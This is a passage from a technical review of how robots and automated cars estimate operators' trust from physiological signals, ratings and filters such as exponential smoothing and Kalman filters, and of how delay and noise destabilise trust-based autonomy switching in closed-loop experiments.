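A robot may have to work with an operator whose signals it has never recorded. Akash and colleagues' general model doesn't show how well trust could be estimated for such an operator, because only its list of features was general. They trained a separate classifier on each participant's own data, including the 12 people whose data had not been used to choose the features. The models by Qin and by Bales are also specific to each person. Qin and colleagues trained each model on 12 trials, or more than two hours of work with a rating every 30 seconds. A new operator would therefore have to give more than 250 ratings before the robot could stop asking for them.

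Signals drift even within one person. In Akash and colleagues' experiment, each participant did all the reliable trials in one block and all the faulty ones in another, so a classifier could also tell the blocks apart by the effects of drying electrode gel or growing tiredness. Some participants did the blocks in the opposite order, but this doesn't solve the problem when each person has their own classifier, because each classifier is trained on only one order. Testing on random windows from both blocks doesn't reveal the problem, because the test windows contain the same drift.

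Using trust ratings as labels can hide a model's delay. Guo and colleagues collected a rating after each block and assumed that trust stayed constant between ratings. Suppose people take 20 seconds to lower their rating after losing trust. A model that matches the ratings perfectly is then 20 seconds late. A model that detects the loss immediately is scored as wrong for those 20 seconds.

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can also affect the loop very differently. Suppose both are right 80% of the time, the operator's trust is constant, and the robot changes mode whenever the output changes. If the first classifier produces an output every second and its errors are independent, the robot changes mode about 19 times a minute. A majority vote over 15 outputs would remove nearly all of these changes, since it would be wrong only 0.4% of the time. If the second classifier's errors come in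 30-second spells separated by two minutes of correct outputs, the robot changes mode less than once a minute. But the vote hardly helps, and each spell lasts long enough for the wrong level of autonomy to change the operator's trust.

Errors in trust estimates from physiological signals probably cluster in time, because a hot room or a stressful task affects many consecutive windows. For one of Akash and colleagues' participants, the classifier detected trust poorly across the whole reliable block.

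The accuracy figures for these classifiers, from 2018 to 2026, come from recordings in which the trust estimate had no effect on the machine's behaviour. Other researchers have used EEG to switch automation on and off, or fed eye-tracking data into a Kalman filter that estimates trust. Once an estimate sets the level of autonomy, it changes what the operator sees and does, and therefore the signals it is based on.

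### Trust, arousal and workload

The main argument for using these signals is their speed. If a sensor gave an accurate trust estimate within 5 seconds, the running example would not overshoot, and nobody would have to answer questions during the task. A designer could make the autonomy rule four times as steep, since the delay margin would still be 8.3 seconds. Bales and colleagues suggest that changes in brain activity may come before changes in behaviour, in which case EEG could reveal a loss of trust before the operator intervened.

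But this assumes that the fast signal reflects trust. The body also responds to effort, fright and surprise, which often change along with trust in experiments. Guo and colleagues made their building task easy, medium or hard, and both trust and mental workload were lowest in the easy version and highest in the hard one. A model that measured only workload could therefore have predicted trust quite well, but it would fail in a job where a higher workload made people trust the robot less.

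Experiments disagree on whether skin conductance rises or falls with trust. In Ayoub and colleagues' model, high skin conductance predicted high trust. They suggest that drivers who trusted the car may have found their game of Tetris more exciting. In a 2019 experiment by Walker, Wang and others, which they cite, people with higher trust had lower skin conductance. If designers calibrated a sensor in one of these settings and used it in the other, its trust estimate could rise when trust fell, and a control loop meant to oppose changes in trust would then reinforce them.

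People can also be aroused before the machine has done anything. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), an experiment on automated driving, people given high-risk information beforehand started the drive in a heightened physiological state. The paper interprets this as possibly a more cautious level of trust, but it could equally be worry about the road, which would not necessarily make them rely on the car less.

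*Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles under Distinct Driving Styles* found different EEG and gaze responses to aggressive and hesitant driving. Participants rated their trust only after each drive, so a loss of trust is hard to separate from a direct reaction to late braking or fast cornering.

Surprise might also be mistaken for distrust. Cheung and colleagues had 30 people listen to songs after a recommendation system predicted whether they would like them. The three systems were right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time, and people gave higher trust ratings to the more accurate systems. Theta power, the strength of EEG activity at 4 to 8 Hz, was lowest for the most accurate system but did not differ significantly between the other two. A system that is right 20% of the time is in one way more predictable than one that is right 50% of the time, because listeners can learn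 to expect the opposite of what it predicts. Theta power might therefore have reflected uncertainty as much as distrust.

In the same experiment, wider pupils before a song predicted a higher enjoyment rating for it, whichever system had made the recommendation. Pupil size during a song also depended on whether the song contradicted the recommendation. An estimator that used pupil size could wrongly record a pleasant surprise as a change in trust.

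Gaze has a more obvious link with trust, because people who trust a machine have less reason to watch it, but a change of task can reverse that link. In a study by Morales-Alvarez and colleagues, people with nothing else to do looked at the road for about 15 seconds at a time and gave the car an average trust score of 4.2 out of 5. While typing a text backwards on a phone, they looked up for less than a second at a time, yet their trust score was only 2.7 to 2.9. An estimator that treated less watching as more trust would have ranked the two conditions in the wrong order.

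During a task that involved reading colour words on a phone, people looked up about 40% more often at 50 km/h than at 30 km/h, but their reported trust did not differ significantly. This could create a feedback loop without any change in trust. Suppose a car drives faster at high autonomy and uses frequent glances as a sign of distrust. When it speeds up, the driver looks up more and the trust estimate falls. The car then lowers its autonomy and slows down, so the driver looks up less and the estimate rises again.

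A fast sensor that responds to something other than trust can be worse than a slow one. Suppose the robot in the running example is at medium autonomy and has a sensor with no delay. A loud noise frightens the operator for 10 seconds and lowers the trust estimate by 0.05, although the operator's trust in the robot hasn't changed. The robot drops to no autonomy at once. It then makes fewer mistakes, so trust rises by about 0.02 during those 10 seconds. When the fright passes, autonomy jumps to 0.18 above its original level and takes most of a minute to settle. A sensor that averaged over 30 seconds would pass on at most a third of the false drop. A questionnaire given every 40 seconds would have only a one-in-four chance of falling during the fright, and even then the operator could answer that the robot was fine.

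The robot's own handovers might cause the arousal. Ayoub and colleagues suggest that drivers in the missed-hazard group may have had a lower workload because they received fewer takeover requests. If handovers can affect workload, a robot that changes how often it hands over control also changes the signals it uses to estimate trust.

With a threshold rule, this could keep a robot switching between modes indefinitely. Suppose the robot uses high autonomy when the estimate is above 0.6, and the operator's trust stays at 0.62. Each mode change, in either direction, alarms the operator enough to lower the estimate by 0.05 for 15 seconds, after a 2-second sensor delay. When the robot switches to high autonomy, the estimate falls to 0.57 after 2 seconds and the robot switches back. This second change alarms the operator again, so the estimate takes another 17 seconds to recover, and the robot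 then returns to high autonomy. The operator gets two handovers every 19 seconds, even though their trust never drops below the threshold.

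## Smoothing the estimate: less noise, more lag

Averaging several measurements reduces the effect of an error in any one of them. But some of those measurements are old, so the estimate also lags further behind current trust.

### Switching caused by noise alone

Suppose a classifier outputs either "trust" or "distrust" every 10 seconds. It is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent. The operator trusts the robot throughout. The robot uses high autonomy after "trust" and low autonomy after "distrust", so it changes mode whenever two consecutive outputs differ. The probability of that is

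2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

With 360 outputs an hour, the robot changes mode about 115 times an hour, or once every 31 seconds. A faster sensor with the same error rate would not help.

A majority vote removes most of these changes. If the program collects the outputs in separate blocks of five and acts on the majority, it goes wrong only when at least three of the five are wrong, which happens in 5.8% of blocks. With 72 blocks an hour, the robot changes mode about eight times an hour. However, the program can make a decision only every 50 seconds. If the operator loses trust late in a block, too few outputs are left to change the result, and the robot doesn't respond until the end of the next block.

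| Method | Share of decisions that are wrong | Mode changes per hour | Time to respond to a real loss of trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act on every output | 20% | 115 | Up to 10 s |
| Moving vote over the last five outputs | 5.8% | 18 | 20–30 s |
| Separate blocks of five | 5.8% | 8 | 20–70 s |
| Separate blocks of nine | 2.0% | 1.5 | 40–130 s |

The response times assume that every output after the loss of trust is correct. The moving vote drops the oldest output and adds the newest every 10 seconds, so it responds sooner than a vote over separate blocks. It also causes more mode changes, because the next output can reverse a close vote.

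Researchers also average trust ratings in blocks. To allow for uncertainty in people's answers, *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* compares the ratings with the model's estimates after averaging both over sets of three trials. If the errors are independent, this reduces the noise by 42%. The comparison took place after the experiment, so the delay did not matter. A robot that averaged this way while working would get a new value only after every third delivery.

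### Exponential smoothing

For an estimate on a continuous scale, one of the simplest methods is exponential smoothing:

new estimate = w × new measurement + (1 − w) × old estimate

The weight w is between 0 and 1. Suppose w is 0.2, a measurement arrives every 10 seconds, and trust suddenly drops from 0.7 to 0.5. If the measurements are accurate, the next three estimates are 0.66, 0.63 and 0.60. After five measurements, the estimate has covered about two-thirds of the drop.

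As MathWorld's *Exponential Smoothing* shows, a measurement that is j steps old has a weight of w(1 − w)^j. In the example, the newest measurement counts for 20% of the estimate, the one before it for 16%, and the one before that for 12.8%. These weights give the average lag and the share of independent noise that remains:

average lag = (1 − w)/w sampling intervals

remaining noise = √(w/(2 − w))

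When w is 0.2, the average lag is four intervals, or 40 seconds, and the noise falls to a third of its original level. Dividing the noise by n requires an average lag of (n² − 1)/2 intervals, so the lag grows roughly with the square of n.

| Weight of the newest measurement | Remaining noise | Average lag with a measurement every 10 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1/2 | 15 s |
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 40 s |
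| 0.12 | 1/4 | 75 s |
| 0.02 | 1/10 | 495 s |

In the running example, if the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on the trust scale, a typical error in the raw measurement would move autonomy across its full range. Smoothing with a weight of 0.2 would cut this to a third of the range. Cutting it to a tenth of the range would take an average lag of more than eight minutes.

A plain average of the last nine measurements reduces noise as much as exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.2, and its average lag is also 40 seconds. Exponential smoothing is easier to program because it stores only one number, but it never drops an old measurement completely.

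Both methods remove much less noise when errors persist from one measurement to the next, as they probably do in physiological signals. Suppose 80% of each error carries over into the next measurement, so an error fades to about a third of its size in 50 seconds. A weight of 0.2 still adds 40 seconds of lag, but it leaves 71% of the noise instead of 33%.

Engineers can put two exponential filters in series to remove more of the fast noise, although the consultancy Greg Stanley and Associates warns that the extra lag is often too much for a control loop. They can also use a nonlinear filter, which smooths small variations heavily and responds faster to large ones. A trust estimator with this kind of filter would react quickly when trust collapsed after a failure, but also to a large false signal, such as one caused by a fright unrelated to the robot.

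### How a Kalman filter sets the weight

With exponential smoothing, the designer picks a fixed weight. A Kalman filter instead calculates the weight from assumptions about how much trust varies between measurements and how noisy the measurements are. It stores an estimate and a variance, which expresses how uncertain the estimate is. For a single quantity such as trust, each cycle has four steps.

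1. Predict the current level of trust from the old estimate, using a model of how trust changes.
2. Add Q to the old variance. Q is the variance of the changes in trust that the model can't predict. (If the model also makes trust return to a settling level, the old variance shrinks a little first.)
3. Calculate the gain, G = predicted variance / (predicted variance + R), where R is the variance of the measurement noise.
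4. Correct the prediction: new estimate = prediction + G × (measurement − prediction). The new variance is (1 − G) × predicted variance.

This gain is the weight of the new measurement and has nothing to do with the loop gain.

For example, the simplest model predicts that trust will stay where it is. Suppose measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so R is 0.01, and trust typically drifts by about 0.022 in 10 seconds, so Q is 0.0005. The old estimate is 0.60, with a variance of 0.002. Adding Q gives a predicted variance of 0.0025, so the gain is 0.0025/0.0125 = 0.2. If the sensor now measures 0.50, the estimate moves a fifth of the way there, to 0.58. The new variance is 0.002 again, so the next gain is also 0.2.

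The filter has settled, and it now does the same as exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.2. It has the same noise and the same 40-second lag. The designer has still made the trade-off, but by choosing Q and R instead of the weight:

| Assumed drift in trust per 10 s | Gain | Remaining noise | Average lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.011 | 0.11 | 24% | 85 s |
| 0.022 | 0.20 | 33% | 40 s |
| 0.045 | 0.36 | 47% | 18 s |

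The settled gain depends only on the ratio of Q to R, so doubling both the assumed drift and noise would leave it unchanged.

A Kalman filter has an advantage when its uncertainty changes. If the example filter's initial estimate of the operator's trust is very uncertain (a standard deviation of 0.3), it gives the first three measurements weights of 0.90, 0.49 and 0.35, so it reaches a reasonable estimate quickly. After a minute without measurements, it gives the next one a weight of 0.33 instead of 0.2.

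The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the Kalman filter as the estimator with the smallest mean squared error for a linear system with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Trust fits these assumptions poorly. It can drop suddenly after a failure, many people lose it faster than they regain it, and questionnaire answers come in steps. The gain also depends only on the assumed variances and the timing of the measurements, so if trust suddenly fell by 0.3, the example filter would correct only a fifth of the difference at each measurement, as it would after a tiny change. If the robot detects that it has failed, a better model can lower the filter's trust prediction before the next measurement arrives.

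A filter with the smallest possible mean squared error may not give the steadiest autonomy, because an error of 0.02 hardly affects that average but can cause a handover when the trust estimate is near a threshold.

Designers also have to find Q and R. According to *Time Dependence in Kalman Filter Tuning* (2021), they normally try different values and score the results. Scoring a trust estimate requires a reference to compare it with, but nobody can observe an operator's true trust. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), which tracks drivers' hidden states with a different kind of filter, has the same problem and compares the filter's output with labels reconstructed afterwards from the whole recording.

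### Estimators that only accumulate

Guo and Yang's estimator, which calculates trust as α/(α + β) from the robot's successes and failures, gives each new result less weight than the one before. Suppose a success adds 20 to α and a failure adds 50 to β, as in one of Guo and Yang's illustrations, and the robot succeeds in 90% of its tasks. Leaving the starting values aside, the estimate settles at about 0.78. Its response to new failures depends heavily on how long the robot has been working:

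| Tasks so far | Fall in the estimate after one failure | Failures in a row needed to lower it to 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 0.0017 | 140 |

After 1,000 tasks, a robot whose gripper had broken could therefore fail 100 times in a row and keep most of its autonomy.

Guo and Yang built this slowing into the model because earlier experiments had found that people's trust stabilises as they gain experience with a machine. It may be a fair description of operators who work with an unchanging robot, and the model assumes that the robot's reliability is constant, but it is much less suitable for detecting changes. The probability distribution around the estimate also narrows with every task, so the calculated uncertainty is lowest when the estimate responds most slowly.

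The usual remedy is to make the estimator gradually forget old results by multiplying α and β by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.95, before adding each new one. One failure then lowers the example estimate by about 0.08, and three failures in a row bring it below 0.6, however long the robot has been working. But even if the robot's reliability is constant, chance runs of successes and failures keep the estimate varying with a standard deviation of about 0.09, almost the full range of the example autonomy rule.

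Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, added forgetting to this kind of model. Their robot arm carried tiles past an obstacle, and the estimator updated at each of 20 steps per task instead of only at the end. They compared it with their own version of Guo and Yang's accumulating model. The robot succeeded in the first two tests, and the accumulating model was closer to the participant's reported trust. The robot failed in the third and fourth tests, and the participant reported high distrust after the third, fourth and fifth. Over those three tests, the accumulating model's error stayed between 18 and 19 percentage points, while the forgetting model's error fell from 8.9 to 3.5 to 0.2 points.

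Forgetting should produce this pattern, but the evidence is thin. The study had only one participant. The new model also updated more often and used a continuous measure of performance instead of success or failure, so the improvement may not come from forgetting.

### A filter inside the loop

All these filters delay the estimate, but in the running example, more smoothing brings the loop closer to oscillation only when the filter is short.

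Let y be the smoothed version of x, the difference between the operator's trust and its equilibrium. If the filter is the only source of lateness, the model becomes

τx′(t) = −x(t) − Ky(t)

Fy′(t) = x(t) − y(t)

where F is the filter's time constant. The second equation is a continuous form of exponential smoothing. A weight of 0.2 every 10 seconds corresponds to an F of about 45 seconds.

This loop cannot sustain an oscillation at any gain, because that would require the total lag around the loop to reach half the oscillation's period. Trust's slow response and the filter each add a lag of less than a quarter of the period, so the total is always less than half.

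The loop can still overshoot, though. Suppose the robot enters an area so difficult that trust would fall by 0.04 if autonomy stayed the same. With a loop gain of 3, trust eventually settles 0.01 lower and autonomy 0.1 lower. Without a filter, both reach these levels without overshooting. With a 60-second filter, autonomy falls by 0.116 before it partly recovers, an overshoot of 16%. Trust also overshoots, falling by a total of 0.017 before it partly recovers, because the robot is slow to reduce its autonomy.

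Real sensors also have some delay. Adding a pure delay to the filtered loop and repeating the earlier cosine derivation gives two conditions:

√(1 + τ²ω²) × √(1 + F²ω²) = K

L* = [π − arctan(τω) − arctan(Fω)]/ω

The first fixes ω, the frequency at which a swing neither grows nor shrinks, and the second gives the delay margin. With τ at 60 seconds and K at 3, the results are:

| Filter time constant | Delay margin | Period at the margin | Share of the swing that passes the filter |
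| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 40.5 s | 133 s | 100% |
| 10 s | 36 s | 147 s | 92% |
| 60 s | 52 s | 267 s | 58% |
| 300 s | 179 s | 757 s | 37% |

The margin first falls and then rises because a filter both delays a swing and shrinks it. A 10-second filter adds about 9 seconds of lag but lets 92% of the swing through, so it barely weakens the feedback. A 300-second filter removes most of any fast swing, so only a very slow one is still strong enough to sustain itself. A 40-second delay matters less in a slow swing, because it is nearly a third of a 133-second cycle but only about a twentieth of a 757-second one. In this example, filters shorter than about 31 seconds reduce the margin and longer ones increase it.

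Whether a filter makes the loop more or less stable depends on how it weights old measurements, not only on its average lag. A plain average over the last 120 seconds and a 60-second exponential filter both have an average lag of 60 seconds, but the plain average lowers the delay margin to about 20 seconds, while the exponential filter raises it to 52. The plain average delays every slow swing by the full 60 seconds. The exponential filter gives recent measurements more weight, so at its delay margin it delays the swing by only about 40 seconds.

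A long filter responds slowly to real losses of trust. If trust dropped suddenly and stayed low, the estimate would register half the drop after 7 seconds with a 10-second filter and after 42 seconds with a 60-second filter. With a 300-second filter, this would take almost three and a half minutes, during which the robot would keep much of the autonomy that its operator no longer trusted it with. In the difficult area, where trust needs to fall by only 0.01, it would fall by 0.025 with the 300-second filter.

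Smoothing makes handovers under a threshold rule rarer but does not stop them. In the earlier example, adding a 60-second filter lengthens the gap between handovers from 35 to 81 seconds. But each mode lasts longer, so trust swings by 0.09 either way instead of 0.04.

### A Kalman filter for drivers' trust

*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) lists three earlier trust estimators that use Kalman filters. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues published one in 2021, for cars that drive themselves but sometimes ask the driver to take over.

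Eighty people each did two drives in a simulator. The car could stay in its lane and keep its speed, but it couldn't steer around abandoned vehicles, so it warned the driver to take over. Each drive had 12 such events. Some groups also got false alarms, missed warnings or both. While the car drove, drivers earned points by finding a Q among many Os on another screen.

The filter predicts trust from the previous estimate and whether the last warning was correct, false or missing. It then corrects this prediction with three measurements taken since the last event: how much the driver looked at the letter task, how much they used the automation, and how quickly they scored points. The model assumes all three rise with trust.

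Azevedo-Sa and colleagues fitted the model to 76 of the drivers and tested it on the other four, one from each group. The typical error was below 10 points out of 100 for one driver and below 20 for the other three. When the first estimate was far from the driver's reported trust, the two usually converged over the following events, but for one driver they had not converged after 12 events. This driver reported less trust after a false alarm, yet looked at the letter task more, used the automation more and scored faster, so the estimate rose.

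The errors of 10 to 20 points are large compared with the changes the filter had to follow. After each event, drivers chose one of five answers, from a significant decrease in trust to a significant increase. Each step counted as 3 points, so one event could change the recorded trust by at most 6 points. The researchers chose the 3-point step themselves, but they report similar results with smaller values.

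The filter also updated only at events. A drive took 10 to 15 minutes, so updates were 50 to 75 seconds apart on average. In the running example, swings grow once exact measurements are more than 42 seconds apart.

The results also illustrate the trade-off in choosing Q and R. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues note that a lower Q, which assumes trust varies less, or a higher R, which assumes noisier measurements, makes the estimate steadier but slower to respond. They used the same values for every driver but concluded that each driver probably needs their own.

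### Ranges instead of averages

Kalman filters need assumptions about the distribution of errors, and one driver rarely provides enough data to check those assumptions. Jeevanandam and Jain assume only that the errors stay within limits. Their estimator outputs every combination of trust, perceived risk and workload that is consistent with the model, the limits and the observations so far. It leaves out trust, risk or workload if that factor doesn't seem to affect whether the driver uses the automation.

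Suppose only trust is being estimated and, in a given second, the model and its error limits allow any value between 0.55 and 0.72. The driver is leaving the car in charge, which in the past they have done only when their trust was at least 0.60, so the range shrinks to 0.60–0.72. If the driver also reports a trust of 0.65, and such reports are wrong by at most 0.05, the range becomes 0.60–0.70. This update involves no averaging, so one informative observation can rule out a wrong value immediately.

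Between informative observations, the range widens. Its half-width follows

next half-width = A × current half-width + ε

where A is the fraction of a deviation in trust that remains after one second, and ε is the largest change per second that the model can't explain. In the running example, A is about 0.983. If ε were only 0.002, the half-width would grow from zero to 0.06 in 40 seconds and eventually level off at 0.12. A range of 0.06 either way already covers more than the whole span of the example autonomy rule.

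Twenty people tested the method in a driving simulator. The car drove itself without errors, though the drivers didn't know this in advance, and the route led through construction zones. Drivers could switch the automation on or off at any time, and the estimator used this choice every second. At some stop signs and red lights, the drivers rated their trust, workload and risk of an accident from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. Jeevanandam and Jain fitted a model to the first part of each person's data and tested it on the rest.

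They excluded five people. Two crashed. The other three never switched the automation on or off in the first part, so the model could not learn what affected their choice. Of the 15 people left, the paper gives individual results for only 14.

The main measure, consistency, is how often the estimated range overlapped the range implied by a new rating that the estimator had not yet used. It was 100% for four people and at least 75% for 11 of the 14. For the other three, it was 50% or 67%. Most of the scores are multiples of 25%, which suggests that many people gave only about four ratings in the test, so 75% may mean three out of four. Overlap is also a fairly easy test to pass, because a wide range can overlap a rating without being much use.

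On average, the ranges covered between 0.42% and 38% of all possible combinations. When the model uses two or three states, these percentages are shares of an area or a volume, so they make the ranges look narrower than they are. The person with the 0.42% figure had a model with two states, trust and risk. If the range was equally wide in both, it covered about 6.5% of the trust scale, enough to move the example rule through about two-thirds of its span. For the person with the 38% figure, the same calculation gives 38% of the scale with one state, 62% with two and 73% with three. Two of the four people with perfect consistency had the widest ranges, at 34% and 38%.

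When no value is consistent with both the model and the observations, the estimator switches to a wider range and refits the model at the next rating. This happened twice for one driver. The second refit increased the error limits, so the later ranges were wider. An ordinary update took less than 0.07 seconds, fast enough for use in a moving car, but refitting took 6 to 10 seconds.

Jeevanandam and Jain also used the estimates to predict whether the driver would be using the automation 15 to 60 seconds later. They compared these predictions with those of a particle filter, which tracks 1,000 possible states, updates each one using the model plus random noise, and gives more weight to those that fit the observations. They scored each method by the chance that it gives a higher probability of reliance to a random moment of automated driving than to one of manual driving. Guessing would score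 0.5.

| Prediction | Set-based estimator, mean | Particle filter, mean | Set-based estimator, median | Particle filter, median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 s ahead | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 30 s ahead | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 45 s ahead | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 60 s ahead | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The set-based estimator had the higher mean every time, but never by more than 0.06, and scores varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.20 to 0.25. The particle filter may also have been at a disadvantage. Its Gaussian noise had a standard deviation equal to the set-based estimator's error limit, so almost a third of its random changes exceeded that limit. It might have done better with its own tuning.

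Oddly, both methods predicted better further ahead. This may be partly because the longer predictions were scored on different moments, since a 60-second prediction is possible only after the first minute. A third method made all its predictions at the start of the test, so its prediction for a given moment was the same at every horizon. Its median score still rose from 0.73 to 0.82 as the horizon grew.

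## What experiments with closed loops show

To show that delay has made the loop oscillate, an experiment has to show that the robot's switching between autonomy levels depends on the feedback and that the timing of the switches changes with the delay. Frequent switching alone isn't enough. A robot may change its autonomy level every half-minute because its trust estimate is late or noisy, because its task gets harder and easier every half-minute, or because its operator's trust really goes up and down. A log of autonomy levels looks much the same in all of these cases.

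### Drivers whose trust went up and down

Trust can swing even without a feedback loop. In *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023), Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues collected trust ratings from 70 students in a driving simulator. Much as in Ayoub and colleagues' 2022 experiment, some students received correct takeover requests, while others experienced false alarms or missed hazards. The experimenters set these errors in advance, so the students' ratings did not affect the car.

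The researchers used k-means clustering to sort the students into three groups with similar data. They called 23 students "oscillators" because their trust moved between high and low, depending on their most recent experience. Another 31 were "believers", whose trust tended to rise, and 16 were "disbelievers", whose trust fell or stayed low.

The name "oscillators" is loose, because the clustering used 48 features, including personality, emotions and trust before the drive, so students could be placed in this group without unusually large swings. On a 0-to-1 scale, the ratings during the drive had a standard deviation of 0.23 among oscillators, 0.15 among believers and 0.26 among disbelievers. These figures combine differences between people with changes over time, but they are not evidence that the oscillators' trust varied the most.

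The timing of the errors could also have produced swings. In the group with missed hazards, the car handled the first event correctly, missed two, handled one, missed two more and handled the last two. A driver who reacted to each event would lose trust and regain it twice in about half an hour. Even with a perfect sensor, a trust-gated car would follow these swings, and its log could look like that of an unstable loop.

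### Tests that separate the causes

Holding the robot's autonomy fixed makes an oscillation die away but leaves noise unchanged. With a threshold rule, this test can give the wrong answer. Suppose measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 causes the switching in the earlier threshold example, where the threshold is 0.6 and trust settles at 0.45 under high autonomy. Once the experimenters fix the robot at high autonomy, trust moves away from the threshold and settles where it takes an error of three standard deviations to cross it. The crossings almost stop, and the experimenters could wrongly conclude that the loop had been oscillating.

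Replaying the switches avoids this problem. The experimenters record when the robot changed mode, then have the operator repeat the task while the robot changes mode at the same times, whatever the new trust estimate is. The operator's trust stays near the threshold, as before. If the loop was oscillating, the new estimate should rise and fall in step with the replayed switches. If noise caused the switching, the errors in the new estimate will be different, so many of its threshold crossings will come at other times.

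A third test is to add a known delay. In the threshold example, the estimate is 20 seconds late and the robot completes a cycle every 70 seconds. If delay is the cause, adding 10 seconds should lengthen the cycle to 100 seconds, and adding 20 seconds instead should lengthen it to 128. If noise is the cause, each switch will come later but the rate of switching will stay about the same. If the task has its own 70-second rhythm, the period will stay at 70 seconds.

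This test needs long recordings. Ten extra seconds of delay should reduce the number of switches from 103 to 72 an hour. If switches happened at random at a rate of about 100 an hour, two hourly counts would typically differ by about 14, so a drop of 31 would be fairly convincing. In ten-minute runs, the drop would be from 17 to 12, which could easily be due to chance.

| Cause of the switching | Autonomy held fixed | Recorded switches replayed | 10 seconds of delay added |
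| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay in the loop | Swings die away | Estimate follows the switches again | Cycle lengthens |
| Measurement noise | Estimate keeps varying, but may stop crossing the threshold | Many crossings come at new times | Rate stays about the same |
| Repeating task | Swings continue | Estimate follows the task | Period stays the same |
| Sensor that responds to the mode | Swings stop | Estimate follows the switches, but separate trust ratings do not | Cycle lengthens |

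The last row covers cases such as an override count that rises whenever the robot has more autonomy, or an operator who is startled by each handover. If the task repeats, the replay also has to start at a different point in the task, or the switches will still line up with the task.

Delay and changes in the task can combine to cause swings in trust. Suppose the robot in the running example uses its graded rule with a slope of 10 and its trust estimate is 30 seconds late. The delay is within the margin of 40.5 seconds, so the loop doesn't sustain an oscillation by itself. But if the task gets harder and easier in a 106-second cycle, the late corrections make the swings in trust about five times as large as they would be with fixed autonomy, assuming the swings are too small to push autonomy to its limits. With no delay, the same feedback would make them about a third smaller than with fixed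 autonomy. If the experimenters held autonomy fixed, the swings would get much smaller but not disappear, because the task would still vary.

### Switching a task by EEG

In experiments supported by NASA, researchers closed a similar loop around engagement, meaning how alert and involved in a task someone is. Engagement differs from trust; a driver who distrusts a car may be highly engaged because they are watching it closely. The experiments are still relevant because they put real people in a loop with a physiological sensor and an on–off rule, and the researchers deliberately reversed the sign of the feedback.

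Their main engagement index is

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

where each term is the strength of EEG activity in a range of frequencies: 13–22 Hz for beta, 8–13 Hz for alpha and 4–8 Hz for theta. Beta tends to be stronger in alert people, and alpha and theta in drowsy ones. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross. In automatic mode, the computer did this and they only watched.

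Under negative feedback, the program switched to automatic mode when the engagement index rose and back to manual when it fell. If watching lowers engagement and steering raises it, each switch counteracts the change that triggered it. Under positive feedback, the program did the reverse, so each switch should amplify that change.

In *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) compared four possible indices by checking whether each produced stable operation under negative feedback and unstable operation under positive feedback. They judged the beta ratio best. By "stable" they meant regular, short cycles between the modes, so frequent switching was intended and was a sign of a good index. In a robot whose autonomy depends on trust, the same switching would be a sign of trouble.

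Pope and colleagues tested only six people. *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* (Freeman, 1995) repeated the experiment with 36 people, 12 for each of three indices. Each person did three 16-minute trials in which the feedback switched between negative and positive every four minutes. The program averaged the index over a 40-second window and updated it every two seconds.

Negative feedback produced more switches than positive feedback only with the beta ratio. Results with the other two indices were inconsistent, with if anything more switches under positive feedback. Average tracking error was 11.07 under negative feedback, 8% lower than the 12.03 under positive feedback. Freeman measured this error only during manual control and, because of technical problems, had tracking data only for the last 18 participants.

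The 40-second window may have smoothed the program's decisions much less than it seems, because the program responded to the direction in which the average was moving rather than to its level. Successive averages share 38 of their 40 seconds, so if all readings have equal weight, the average rises whenever the newest two seconds of EEG have a higher index than the two seconds that have just dropped out of the window. With independent noise, the direction would reverse at half of the updates, or about once every four seconds, and a longer window would not help.

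Later versions compared the average with the participant's own baseline, because the original rule could automate the task when engagement was rising but still low. *Evaluation of a Psychophysiologically Controlled Adaptive Automation System* (Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues, 2000) tested each rule in a separate experiment. Participants tracked better under negative feedback with both rules.

### A shorter window

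Freeman's 1995 report listed the window length and the time between updates as still needing tests. *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a later test of window length, in which 14 students did the tracking task with a 4-second window and with a 20-second one. The data in these windows were on average 2 and 10 seconds old. The program updated the index every two seconds in both cases, so the experiment did not test the update rate.

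| | 4-second window | 20-second window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of switches | 42.4 | 15.9 |
| Average tracking error | 13.1 | 17.9 |

The students tracked best with the short window and negative feedback together. The other three combinations did not differ significantly from one another.

An oscillating loop with an on–off rule should switch more often when its lag is shorter, so the number of switches fits that explanation. But it also fits noise. Suppose successive readings are independent and vary around the baseline. Two successive averages of n readings then have a correlation of 1 − 1/n, because they share all but one reading. For bell-curve noise, the chance that the two averages fall on opposite sides of the baseline is

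share of updates that cause a switch = arccos(1 − 1/n) / π

If this experiment used the baseline rule, noise alone would give a switching rate of 33% with a 4-second window, which contains two readings, and 14% with a 20-second window, which contains ten. Noise would therefore cause 2.3 times as many switches with the short window, and the students had 2.7 times as many. The result shows that a shorter window can come with more switching and better tracking, but it doesn't show that lag was making the loop oscillate.

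### Giving one person's switches to another

Freeman's participants might have tracked better under negative feedback simply because they changed modes more often. Scallen and colleagues' pilots tracked best when control changed every 15 seconds on a fixed schedule, without any measurement of their engagement.

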